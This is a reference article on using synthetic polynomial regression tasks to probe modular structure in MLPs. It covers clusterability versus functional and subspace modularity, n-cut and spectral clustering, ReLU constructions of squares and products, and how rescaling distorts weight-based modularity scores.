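# Synthetic regression tasks for probing modular structure in neural networks

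## Why made-up regression tasks are used to look for modules

A synthetic regression task is a prediction problem whose correct answers come from a formula that a researcher chose. The researcher draws random inputs, computes the outputs from the formula, and trains a small neural network to reproduce them. Since the formula has known parts, such as a square or a product, the researcher can look for matching parts in the trained network. A module is a part of a network that does one piece of the computation largely independently of the rest. Researchers use these tasks to study whether ordinary training produces modules when nobody builds them in.

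### The networks and their training

Most of these networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers. Each neuron multiplies each value from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinearity to the sum. The usual nonlinearity is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A leaky ReLU instead scales negative values down, for example to a tenth. Without the nonlinearity, the network would be equivalent to a single linear map, which can't compute the square of an input.

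Regression means predicting numbers instead of categories. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce the mean squared error. With $N$ examples and $m$ outputs per example, this is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{y}_{ij}-y_{ij})^2,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the network's output and $y$ is the value from the formula. Many of the formulas are polynomials, which are sums of monomials; a monomial is a product of powers of the inputs, such as $x^2y$. The error depends on the outputs alone. Two networks with the same outputs get the same score, however tangled one of them is inside, so any preference for separate parts has to come from the way training moves through the possible weights, or from some added pressure.

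One such pressure is a regulariser, a term added to the training loss that penalises some property. L1 adds $\lambda\sum|w|$, the absolute sizes of the weights, and L2 adds $\lambda\sum w^2$, their squares. L1 pushes a weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is, so many weights end up at or very near zero. The L2 push is proportional to the weight, which leaves many small weights but few at or very near zero. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained MLPs on several arithmetic rules at once. They got compact, rule-specific sets of weights with L1 and larger, less specialised ones with L2, and offer the difference in how the two penalties act near zero as a possible explanation.

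Pruning is a blunter method that repeatedly sets the smallest weights to zero during the last phase of training, until a chosen share of them is gone. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained their MLPs for 20 passes through the data, then for 20 more with pruning, which raised the share of zeroed weights from 50% to 90%.

### Three claims under one word

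Filan and colleagues argue that modules would make a neural network more transparent, because an analyst could inspect each one separately and then combine the results to understand the whole. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, add that if functions used separate weights, retraining one would leave the others undamaged. But "the network is modular" can mean at least three things, and not all of them bring these benefits.

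A claim that a network is modular can mean that it is clusterable, which is to say that its neurons divide into groups with strong weights inside each group and weak weights between groups. Filan and colleagues use this definition. It depends only on the learned weights, so it needs no data and no theory of what the network is doing, but it also leaves open whether a group does anything in particular. Csordás and colleagues object that these clusters may not match functions at all, because neurons can do little more than carry signals, and two functions can pass through the same neurons while using different weights.

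They prefer functional modularity, which means that removing one part of a network harms one computation and spares the others. To test for it, they freeze a trained network and learn an on/off switch for every weight, so that only the weights a given function needs stay on. In one of their tasks, a network does two separate additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each modulo 100. When they deleted the weights the first addition needed, a feedforward network's accuracy on that addition fell from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. Deleting the second addition's weights left accuracy at 21% on the second and 92% on the first. Neuroscientists call this two-way pattern a double dissociation and treat it as the best evidence that two functions rely on separable mechanisms.

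The remaining claim is subspace modularity. At any moment, the activity of a layer with 100 neurons is a point in a 100-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. If each computation occupies its own direction, running diagonally between the axes, every neuron takes part in several computations, but removing the activity along one direction would still damage only one of them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have often equated a lack of specialised neurons with a lack of modularity, although a computation can be modular even when no neuron is specialised.

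An invented example, small enough to check by hand, pulls the claims apart. Let a network copy two inputs to two outputs, $y_1=x_1$ and $y_2=x_2$, through two hidden neurons without a nonlinearity. Suppose training lands on

$$h_1=x_1+x_2,\quad h_2=x_1-x_2,\quad y_1=\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1+h_2),\quad y_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1-h_2).$$

All the weights in each layer have the same size, so there is no good way to divide the neurons into groups, and deleting $h_1$ ruins both outputs. By the standards of clusterability and of single neurons, the network is not modular. But subtracting the two neurons' average from each, which removes only the activity they have in common, sets the first output to zero and leaves the second at exactly $x_2$. The network does the two jobs separately, in directions at 45 degrees to the neurons.

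Evidence from trained image classifiers also suggests that weight clusters are only loosely related to function, so neither can be reliably inferred from the other. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared clusters found by an algorithm with random groups of neurons of the same size in the same layer. Clusters that were unusually important to performance turned up more often than chance would predict, though the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. Neurons in a cluster also responded to shared features of the input more consistently than those in random groups, except when the feature was the class label itself.

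### What a chosen formula adds

All of these tests are harder to interpret when the task is to classify images. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from the same line of work, reports the effect of silencing groups of neurons in a network that classified pictures of clothing. It counted a group as important if the group made up at least 5% of its layer and silencing it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than silencing any of 100 random groups of equal size did. Some groups met these criteria, but the paper warns that it gives almost no understanding of what the modules do. The drop in accuracy measures overall damage, but it is hard to tell whether silencing a group damages some sub-tasks more than others, because nobody has a list of the sub-tasks involved in recognising a shirt.

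With a chosen formula there is such a list. The designer knows at least one correct decomposition of the task, having written it. If the target is $x^2+y$, then one part could compute the square, another could carry $y$ along, and the output could add them. The designer can ask whether the trained network has a group of neurons, a set of weights or a subspace for the square, and whether removing it leaves $y$ intact. Csordás and colleagues give a further reason for using artificial tasks, which is that a simple enough dataset isolates one property at a time. Their double-addition task, for instance, asks only whether a network reuses its machinery when it has to do the same operation twice. (Mostly it does not.)

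However, a positive result from this test is more informative than a negative one. Finding parts that match the designer's decomposition and pass a removal test is decent evidence that training found that decomposition, but failing to find them can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Two ways to be misled

The network may have found another valid decomposition. Even $x^2y^2$ can be computed either by squaring $x$ and $y$ and multiplying the results, or by multiplying $x$ by $y$ and squaring the product. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in MLPs small enough to check every candidate explanation. One MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found many sub-networks that each reproduced XOR perfectly, and several consistent interpretations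 of any one sub-network. Two different algorithms also passed a test in which the experimenter changes an intermediate value and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. These MLPs computed logic gates rather than continuous functions, but a larger regression network seems unlikely to have fewer alternatives.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) makes a related point using a regression task with four inputs and four outputs, where each output is a nonlinear function of its own input. The modular solution keeps the four channels separate throughout the network. Far more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later, and the mean squared error does not penalise this mixing. On this account, an ordinary network that doesn't show four channels has still learned the task,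 using one of these more numerous mixed solutions.

The measure may also miss matching parts that are present. Saha and colleagues found a clear case in recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) trained on a set of cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks with no shared computational requirements, and scored how well removing one part of the network hurt one task without hurting the other. In networks with the tanh nonlinearity, which flattens out for large positive and negative inputs, removing sets of neurons scored 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 when the search could rotate the axes before removing anything, and to 0.47 when it could use a more general linear change of axes. A researcher who looked only at neurons would have reported no modules. A search with more freedom is also more likely to find a separation that fits the sample by luck, so Saha and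 colleagues measure the damage on data they did not use to find the subspaces.

Solutions that mix and unmix, such as the two-neuron network above, don't fit clearly under either of these two errors. If a subspace counts as a part, the network uses the designer's decomposition in rotated form; otherwise, it uses a different decomposition.

### Where the question came from

The idea that pruning might produce modules comes from evolutionary biology. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) simulated the evolution of small networks attached to an eight-pixel "retina". The networks had to decide whether a certain kind of pattern appeared on both the left and the right half, so this task too had known parts. After 25,000 generations of selection for performance alone, the best division of a network into two groups never separated the left inputs from the right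 inputs. When selection also penalised connections, it did so in 56% of trials. High-performing networks existed at every level of modularity, which helps to explain why selection for performance alone did not favour the modular ones. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found the same for modules nested within modules. Without a penalty on connections, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

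Pruning is a rough counterpart of a connection cost, and both the 2020 paper and its 2021 successor cite Clune and colleagues as their reason for using it. In that earlier work, however, a connection cost also raised modularity, though by less, on a version of the retina task with no separate halves to find. Groups in a pruned network may therefore reflect the pruning more than the task. To account for this, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* compares each network with copies of itself whose weights have been shuffled within each layer. All ten networks trained on clothing pictures without dropout (a technique that randomly silences neurons during training) were more clusterable than every one of their 320 shuffled copies. So were seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on small photographs. The paper adds that even the clusterable networks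 were still rather monolithic in absolute terms.

Something about learning seemed to make networks more clusterable. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. When the networks could not learn the labels, they were no more clusterable after pruning than their shuffled copies. When the training set was small enough for networks without dropout to memorise, all ten of those networks were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies.

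One early guess was that different regions of a network handle different types of input. To test it, Filan and colleagues mixed two datasets, handwritten digits and pictures of vertical lines. They expected the mixture to give more clusterable networks than either dataset alone, but the resulting networks fell in between. They also tested whether clusterability comes from "different parts of the network independently computing different things". They placed two images side by side and made the label the sum of the two classes modulo 10, so that a network would benefit from processing each half separately before combining the results. As a control, they used pairs from the same class, labelled with that class. The networks trained on sums were more clusterable than their shuffled copies by a wider margin than the controls were. Their raw clusterability scores after pruning were higher than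 the controls' for digits but lower for clothing, so the results support the hypothesis only weakly.

Another limitation of side-by-side images is that the designer knows the two halves can be processed separately, but not how a network should recognise the digit in either one. With a polynomial, the designer knows the full structure of the task. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs to output 512 polynomials of the same two numbers, each a sum of monomials from a small shared set. They reasoned that a network might compute the monomials somewhat independently and combine them at the output. The networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but that result alone does not establish that any cluster computes a monomial.

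## What a polynomial task asks a network to compute

The target with 512 polynomials looks large, but it has only nine building blocks. For each training example, Filan and colleagues draw two numbers, $x$ and $y$, independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each number can have an exponent of 0, 1 or 2, which gives nine monomials:

$$1,\quad x,\quad y,\quad x^2,\quad y^2,\quad xy,\quad x^2y,\quad xy^2,\quad x^2y^2.$$

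Each polynomial is a sum of some of these nine monomials, where every coefficient is either 0 or 1. This gives $2^9=512$ polynomials, and the network has one output for each. If $x=2$ and $y=-1$, for example, the correct value is 3 for the output $x^2+y$ and 4 for the output $x+xy+x^2y^2$. The correct value is always 0 for the polynomial with no monomials, and always 1 for the polynomial with only the constant monomial 1. The network has two inputs and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

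Filan and colleagues note that each of the eight non-constant monomials appears in 256 of the polynomials. A network could therefore compute a monomial once and use the result 256 times, which is one reason they expected somewhat independent parts for the monomials. They also point out that a network can compute $x^2y^2$ from $x^2$ and $y^2$. This would make the parts less independent, because removing the part for $x^2$ would also damage $x^2y^2$. The network could avoid this by computing $x^2$ twice, but it would need more neurons.

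Filan and colleagues do not analyse the target further. The calculations in the rest of this section were done for this reference, and any published theorems they use are cited.

Even a network that kept the monomials perfectly separate up to the last hidden layer would have to mix them at the output. Only 16 outputs contain exactly one non-constant monomial (each of the eight, with and without the constant 1), and two contain none. The other 494 contain at least two. If one neuron carries each non-constant monomial and connects, with equal weights, to the 256 outputs that need it, there are 2,048 connections. If each output is then grouped with one of its monomials, at most 510 of these connections, about a quarter, stay inside a group. Weak clustering around the output layer could therefore occur even if the hidden layers keep the monomials well separated.

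### Nine numbers behind 512 labels

Stack the nine monomials into a column vector $m$. Let $B$ be a matrix with 512 rows and 9 columns, where each row lists the coefficients of one polynomial. The vector of labels is then

$$t = Bm.$$

Nine rows of $B$ contain a single 1, each in a different column, so $B$ has rank 9. The network therefore needs to compute only nine independent functions, however many outputs it has. The output biases can provide one of these, the constant, which leaves eight functions for the 256 neurons in the last hidden layer to represent.

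The same matrix shows what an error in a monomial costs. Suppose the network's outputs equal $B\hat{m}$ for some estimates $\hat{m}$ of the monomials, and let $e=\hat{m}-m$ be the errors. Each monomial appears in 256 rows of $B$, and each pair of monomials appears together in 128, so

$$B^\top B = 128\,(I+J),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is the matrix of all ones. The squared error on one example, averaged over the 512 outputs, is therefore

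$$\frac{1}{512}\lVert Be\rVert^2=\frac{1}{4}\left(\lVert e\rVert^2+\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2\right).$$

If the outputs don't have the form $B\hat{m}$, the part that doesn't fit adds its own squared error on top.

Because of the term with the sum, errors of the same sign raise the average squared error more than errors that cancel. If the network overestimates $x^2$ by 0.1 and underestimates $y^2$ by 0.1, the average squared error is 0.005. If it overestimates both by 0.1, the average is 0.015. The difference is largest when all nine monomials have the same error, which makes the average ten times what it would be for errors of the same total squared size that sum to zero. The formula therefore weights the nine monomials equally but gives extra weight to their sum. That sum factorises as $(1+x+x^2)(1+y+y^2)$, so it is easy to compute without isolating any monomials except $x$, $x^2$, $y$ and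 $y^2$.

Nothing in the loss requires a network to hold the monomials themselves. Take any invertible $9\times 9$ matrix $A$ and let the last hidden layer supply the mixtures $z=Am$. Output weights of $BA^{-1}$ then give

$$BA^{-1}z = BA^{-1}Am = Bm = t,$$

which is exactly right. For instance, the layer could hold $x^2+y^2$ and $x^2-y^2$ in place of $x^2$ and $y^2$. An output that needs $x^2$ would add half of each. No neuron would carry $x^2$ alone, although the monomial would still have its own direction in the layer's activity, which is the situation that subspace modularity describes.

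Pruning could break this tie by pushing a network towards separate monomials, which need fewer output connections than mixtures do. But pruning the last layer to a tenth of its weights doesn't force it to have separate monomials. The layer has $256\times 512=131{,}072$ weights, so about 13,100 would remain. A ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, so a function that takes both signs needs two neurons, one for the positive part and one for the negative. Eight thoroughly mixed functions would therefore need 16 neurons and at most $16\times 512=8{,}192$ output connections, which is fewer than the number remaining.

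### Which monomials matter most to the error

For a standard normal variable, the mean of $x^2$ is 1, the mean of $x^4$ is 3, and odd powers have a mean of zero. The variance of $x^2$ is therefore $3-1^2=2$. Since $x$ and $y$ are independent, the variance of $x^2y$ is $3\times 1=3$, and that of $x^2y^2$ is $3\times 3-1^2=8$.

These differences affect how much the network loses by neglecting a monomial. If it replaces a monomial by its mean and gets everything else right, the average squared error is half the variance, because half the outputs include the monomial. It can do somewhat better by adjusting the other monomials to compensate. The best stand-in for $x^2y^2$, for example, is $x^2+y^2-1$, because

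$$x^2y^2=(x^2+y^2-1)+(x^2-1)(y^2-1),$$

and the last product has no correlation with any of the other monomials. It has a variance of 4, so the remaining error is 2.

| Monomial | Variance | Error if the network uses its mean | Error with the best compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ or $y$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| $xy$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x^2$ or $y^2$ | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| $x^2y$ or $xy^2$ | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
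| $x^2y^2$ | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Mean squared error therefore gives monomials of higher degree more influence on training, even though the designers gave every monomial the same coefficient. Leaving out $x^2y^2$ adds six to eight times as much error as leaving out $x$.

The variance of the labels gives a baseline for judging a trained network. The formula for the error also works for variances. The nine variances sum to 21, and the sum of all nine monomials has a variance of 33, so the average label variance is

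$$\frac{21+33}{4}=13.5.$$

A network that always output each label's mean would have an average squared error of 13.5. Without regularisation, the loss was typically near 0.01, less than a thousandth of that. This is also far below 0.33, the smallest error in the last column of the table, so a network with that loss can't be building its outputs from only seven of the eight non-constant monomials.

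Large inputs also have a disproportionate effect. In about 9% of examples, at least one of $x$ and $y$ has an absolute value above 2, and these examples account for about 80% of the mean square of $x^2y^2$. A network can thus have a noticeable loss because it handles these rare inputs badly, even if its parts match the monomials well on ordinary inputs.

### Several routes to the same monomial

Besides mixing the monomials in the last layer, a network can compute each one in different ways. It can produce $x^2y^2$ by multiplying $x^2$ by $y^2$, by squaring $xy$, or by multiplying $x^2y$ by $y$. These routes have different intermediate steps, so the damage from removing a part should depend on the route. If the network squares $xy$, removing the part that computes $xy$ should ruin $x^2y^2$ but leave $x^2$ and $y^2$ intact. If it multiplies the two squares, removing that part should leave $x^2y^2$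 intact.

Products raise the same problem, because an MLP has no built-in multiplication. Mathematicians who build multiplying networks by hand usually turn the product into squares. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) uses a difference of two squares,

$$xy=\tfrac{1}{4}\left((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right),$$

while *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses three parallel branches that square $x+y$, $x$ and $y$:

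$$xy=\tfrac{1}{2}\left((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\right).$$

Both ways of computing $xy$ take three squarings in this task, so the number of squarings doesn't favor either. The outputs need $x^2$ and $y^2$ anyway, so the formula with three squares adds only the square of $x+y$. The formula with a difference of two squares uses the squares of $x+y$ and $x-y$. These sum to $2x^2+2y^2$, so the network only has to square $x$ as well to recover both $x^2$ and $y^2$. But removing the square of $x-y$ would damage $y^2$ and $xy$ in a network that uses the second formula, whereas a network that uses the first has no such part to remove.

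### How a ReLU network makes a square

A ReLU network with one input can only produce a graph made of straight segments. The curve $x^2$ has no straight segment, so such a network can approximate it but never match it exactly.

The simplest method uses a single hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a bend at one point. If the segments have equal width $h$ and meet the curve at their ends, the largest gap between them and $x^2$ is $h^2/4$. Nearly all draws from a standard normal distribution lie between $-4$ and 4. Across that range, 32 segments reduce the largest gap to about 0.016, and 256 segments reduce it to about 0.0002. One of the four hidden layers would therefore have room for a good approximation of $x^2$. Each neuron would contribute only one bend, and the square would appear only in their weighted sum, so a module for a square in a ReLU network has to be a group of neurons.

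Depth makes a more compact method possible. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, starts with a tooth-shaped function on the interval from 0 to 1, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}2x, & x<\tfrac12\\ 2(1-x), & x\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Three ReLU neurons can compute it. Feeding the result back into another copy of $g$ gives two teeth, a third copy gives four, and each further copy doubles the number again. Write $g_s$ for the function after $s$ copies. Yarotsky shows that subtracting these sawtooth functions from $x$, each at a quarter of the previous one's scale, gives the approximation

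$$x^2\approx x-\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{g_s(x)}{4^s},$$

with an error of at most $2^{-2m-2}$. One copy leaves an error of up to 1/16, and four copies leave an error of up to 1/1,024. The number of straight segments doubles with every copy, whereas the number of neurons grows by a fixed amount.

In this construction, connections can skip layers, which they can't do in an ordinary MLP. The difference doesn't matter much, because *The universal approximation power of finite-width deep ReLU networks* (2018) gives an equivalent fully connected network that is only five neurons wide and has no skip connections.

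Yarotsky multiplies $x$ and $y$ using three copies of the squaring network, applied to $x+y$, $x$ and $y$. He first scales the inputs down to fit between 0 and 1, which requires an upper limit on their size. Normally distributed inputs have no such limit, so the guarantee covers most examples in the 512-polynomial task but never all. Far enough from the origin, the output of any ReLU network grows at most in proportion to the size of its input, whereas $x^2y^2$ can grow as the fourth power of that size.

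A network with a fixed number of layers can't keep adding sawtooth functions. Yarotsky proves that with $k$ hidden layers, the number of neurons must grow at least in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-1/(2k)}$ as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. (His formula also counts the input and output layers.) For four hidden layers the exponent is $-1/8$, so the bound only doubles when the permitted error becomes 256 times smaller. An actual network may need more neurons than this minimum. However, *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) constructs approximations of $x^2$ whose error shrinks like $N^{-L}$ for networks with width proportional to $N$ and depth proportional to $L$, so extra width can also reduce the error greatly. Four layers of 256 neurons seem ample for a handful of squares and products, even if the network uses them inefficiently. It could compute each monomial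 with separate neurons or mix the computations together.

### A rival set of parts

There is also a tidy way to organise the whole computation that doesn't use monomials as its parts. It starts from the fact that each neuron in the first hidden layer receives only a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$. A group of such neurons that all receive multiples of the same sum, say $s=x+y$, can approximate $s^2$, $s^3$ and $s^4$ at once, by combining the same bends with different output weights. Four groups, for $x$, $y$, $x+y$ and $x-y$, are enough to produce every monomial in the task:

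$$\begin{aligned}
x^2y&=\tfrac{1}{6}\left((x+y)^3-(x-y)^3-2y^3\right),\\
xy^2&=\tfrac{1}{6}\left((x+y)^3+(x-y)^3-2x^3\right),\\
x^2y^2&=\tfrac{1}{12}\left((x+y)^4+(x-y)^4-2x^4-2y^4\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The product $xy$ is the difference of squares given earlier, and the powers of $x$ and $y$ come from their own groups.

Such a network would have four distinct parts, each handling one direction in the input plane. Removing the group for $x+y$ would damage $xy$, $x^2y$, $xy^2$ and $x^2y^2$ together and leave $x$, $y$, $x^2$ and $y^2$ intact. A researcher who looked only for one part per monomial would conclude that the network did not handle the four mixed monomials modularly. A researcher who looked for parts that compute functions of a single weighted sum of the inputs would find the four parts. Trained networks may not work this way, but a search for modules in this task should consider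 the possibility.

### How many neurons the monomials need

For smooth nonlinearities, there are exact counts. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, show that four neurons can multiply two numbers. They feed $u+v$, $u-v$ and the negatives of both into a smooth function $\sigma$ and combine the results:

$$uv\approx\frac{\sigma(u+v)+\sigma(-u-v)-\sigma(u-v)-\sigma(-u+v)}{4\,\sigma''(0)}.$$

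Near zero, $\sigma$ is approximately the sum of a constant, a linear term and a squared term. The constant and linear terms cancel in this combination, and the squared terms leave the difference of squares. The approximation improves as $u$ and $v$ get smaller, so the network scales its inputs down and then scales its output up.

Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, extend this to every monomial. To approximate $x_1^{r_1}\cdots x_n^{r_n}$ as closely as desired, a network with a single hidden layer needs exactly

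$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(r_i+1)$$

neurons, while a deep network needs at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(7\lceil\log_2 r_i\rceil+4\right).$$

The theorem assumes bounded inputs and a nonlinearity whose Taylor series has no zero coefficients up to twice the monomial's degree. Rolnick and Tegmark point out that a fixed number of ReLUs can't approximate a curve arbitrarily well, since a better approximation always takes more straight segments.

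When a product has many variables, a deep network can compute it with far fewer neurons than a shallow one. Multiplying 20 inputs takes $2^{20}$ neurons, about a million, in a single hidden layer, but at most 80 in a deep network. To test whether networks could learn such compact solutions, Rolnick and Tegmark trained networks of various depths and widths to multiply 20 numbers drawn between 0 and 2. The width needed for a good fit fell quickly as layers were added, roughly in line with their theory, and they report similar results with ReLUs. They measured accuracy and did not look for the intermediate products inside the networks.

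The monomials in the 512-polynomial task are too small for depth to save many neurons. In one hidden layer, $xy$ needs four neurons, $x^2y$ needs six and $x^2y^2$ needs nine. The general upper bounds for deep networks are 8, 15 and 22. A deep network can compute $x^2y^2$ with seven neurons, using four to multiply $x$ by $y$ and three to square the product, but that is only two fewer than one hidden layer needs.

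Sharing saves much more than depth does. If a network with one hidden layer gave each of the nine monomials its own neurons, it would need $1+2+2+4+3+3+6+6+9=36$. By this reference's own calculation, nine shared neurons can do the whole job. Let $a$ and $b$ each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1, and let the nine neurons compute $\sigma(\delta(ax+by))$ for a small number $\delta$. Different output weights then extract different monomials. For example,

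$$x^2\approx\frac{\sigma(\delta x)+\sigma(-\delta x)-2\sigma(0)}{\sigma''(0)\,\delta^2}$$

uses three of the nine neurons, and $x^2y^2$ uses all of them. The other monomials follow in the same way, provided that the value and first four derivatives of $\sigma$ at zero are not zero. Under the stronger assumption of Rolnick and Tegmark, $x^2y^2$ needs nine neurons even on its own, so the other 511 outputs require no additional hidden neurons.

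In this solution, every neuron contributes to four of the nine monomials. Removing any neuron damages several monomials, and no division of the neurons into groups matches the designers' list. So if training favoured the fewest neurons, it would favour sharing neurons across monomials over using separate parts.

This extreme solution is unlikely in practice because it needs very large output weights. With $\delta=0.1$, the contribution of $x^2y^2$ inside the hidden layer shrinks by a factor of 10,000, and the output weights must grow by the same factor to compensate. Lin and colleagues note that ordinary training can't reach arbitrarily large weights, although they consider a scale of about a tenth good enough for multiplying two numbers. L1 or L2 regularisation would penalise such large weights heavily. It would therefore favour using more neurons with smaller weights, and the network could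 then share fewer neurons between monomials.

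## How modular structure is measured in a trained network

A network trained on the 512-polynomial task might keep its monomials separate, blend them, or organise itself around weighted sums of the inputs. To find out which, researchers use some measures based only on the weights and others based on the activity of the neurons. These measures can give completely different results for the same network. The small worked examples below are this reference's own calculations.

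### From weights to groups of neurons

Filan and colleagues treat an MLP as a graph whose nodes are its neurons, inputs and outputs. An edge connects two nodes if the weight between them is non-zero. The edge's strength $A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of that weight, so $-0.9$ counts as much as $0.9$. The graph excludes biases and any neuron that has lost all its connections to pruning.

The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its lines, $d_i=\sum_j A_{ij}$. The volume of a group $X$, written $\text{vol}(X)$, is the sum of its members' degrees. If $W(X,\bar X)$ is the total strength of the lines that lead from $X$ to neurons outside it, the n-cut of a division into $k$ groups is

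$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Each term is the share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group. Dividing by the volume prevents trivial divisions from scoring well. For example, splitting off one weakly connected neuron cuts little weight, but all of that neuron's connections lead out of its group, so that group's term is 1, the maximum.

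If you pick one of the $k$ groups uniformly at random, and then pick one of the connections attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the connection's strength, the n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that the connection leads out of the group. A connection between two members of the group counts twice because it is attached at both ends. Filan and colleagues use 12 groups, and their untrained MLPs had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, or a probability of about 86%. After training on handwritten digits without a regulariser, the average n-cut was 10.0. Pruning lowered it to 8.9, which means that about 74% of a typical group's connection weight still led to other groups.

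Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for a graph of this size, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called spectral clustering. It starts from the normalised Laplacian,

$$L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}(D-A),$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every neuron, and its eigenvalue is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. If the graph consisted of $k$ completely separate pieces, exactly $k$ eigenvalues would be zero. The algorithm takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses them to give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and then runs k-means, a standard method that sorts points into $k$ clusters around central points. The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, whereas Qian and colleagues infer the number of clusters in each layer from the largest gap between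 neighbouring eigenvalues.

### A worked example with six neurons

Suppose a network has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. The weights along each channel ($x_1$ to $h_1$ to $y_1$, and $x_2$ to $h_2$ to $y_2$) are 0.9, and the four weights between the channels are 0.1. We divide the neurons by channel.

Each input and each output has a degree of $0.9+0.1=1$, and each hidden neuron has a degree of 2, so each group has a volume of 4. The four lines between the groups have a total strength of 0.4. The n-cut is therefore

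$$\frac{0.4}{4}+\frac{0.4}{4}=0.2,$$

and the chance that a randomly drawn connection leaves its group is 10%. Spectral clustering would find this division. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian is 0.2, and its eigenvector is $+1$ on one channel and $-1$ on the other.

If all eight weights are 0.5 instead, the volumes stay the same but the lines between the groups have a total strength of 2. The n-cut rises to $2/4+2/4=1$, and no other division into two groups gives a lower value. The lowest n-cut is also 1 for the network from the first section that copies two inputs through their sum and difference, so the measure does not detect that network's separate directions.

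### The same function with a different score

ReLU neurons cause a problem for any measure of this kind because their weights can be rescaled without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten also multiplies its output by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the change exactly.

Apply this to $h_1$ in the network with separate channels. Its incoming weights become 9 and 1, and its outgoing weights become 0.09 and 0.01. The first channel now has a volume of 19.39, the second has a volume of 4.81, and the lines between them have a total strength of 1.21. The n-cut of the same division is

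$$\frac{1.21}{19.39}+\frac{1.21}{4.81}\approx 0.31.$$

Exactly a tenth of the network's total weight still crosses between the channels. The score rises because the n-cut counts both groups equally, and one group is now much smaller, with a quarter of its weight crossing to the other.

The best division also changes. The output $y_1$ now has a weight of 0.09 from its own channel and 0.1 from the other, so moving it to the other group lowers the n-cut to 0.30. The clustering would put $y_1$ in the wrong channel, even though it depends on the inputs exactly as it did before.

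Rescaling can also make a thoroughly mixed network look modular. In the network with all weights at 0.5, we can multiply the incoming weights of $h_1$ by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, then do the reverse to $h_2$. The inputs then have strong connections only to $h_1$, and the outputs only to $h_2$.

| Network | Division | N-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | By channel | 0.20 |
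| Separate channels, $h_1$ rescaled | By channel | 0.31 |
| Separate channels, $h_1$ rescaled | Best division, with $y_1$ in the wrong group | 0.30 |
| All weights 0.5 | By channel | 1.00 |
| All weights 0.5, $h_1$ and $h_2$ rescaled in opposite ways | Inputs with $h_1$, outputs with $h_2$ | 0.02 |

Filan and colleagues corrected for this problem in one experiment, where they added a regulariser that rewards clusterability directly. They expected it to push the network towards rescalings that lower the n-cut without making the network more modular, so after each training step they rescaled every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2. With the biases at zero, this correction would restore scores of 0.2 and 1 in the table, whatever the rescaling. They applied it only when using the regulariser, so the n-cuts of their ordinary networks depend partly on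 how training happened to scale each neuron. Ordinary training does not reward rescalings that lower the n-cut, so a distortion as large as the one in the table is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

### Tiny groups and too few groups

The n-cut can also fall to zero when most of the network is not modular. If pruning leaves two neurons connected only to each other, and they form their own group, that group's term is zero. With eleven such pairs and everything else in a twelfth group, the n-cut is zero, however densely connected the twelfth group is. Filan and colleagues occasionally got near-zero scores of this kind when they trained with L2, because small groups of neurons were effectively cut off from the rest of the network. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This is reasonable, since the low scores did not reflect the structure of the bulk of the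 network, but it means they selected their L2 networks partly on the quantity they were measuring.

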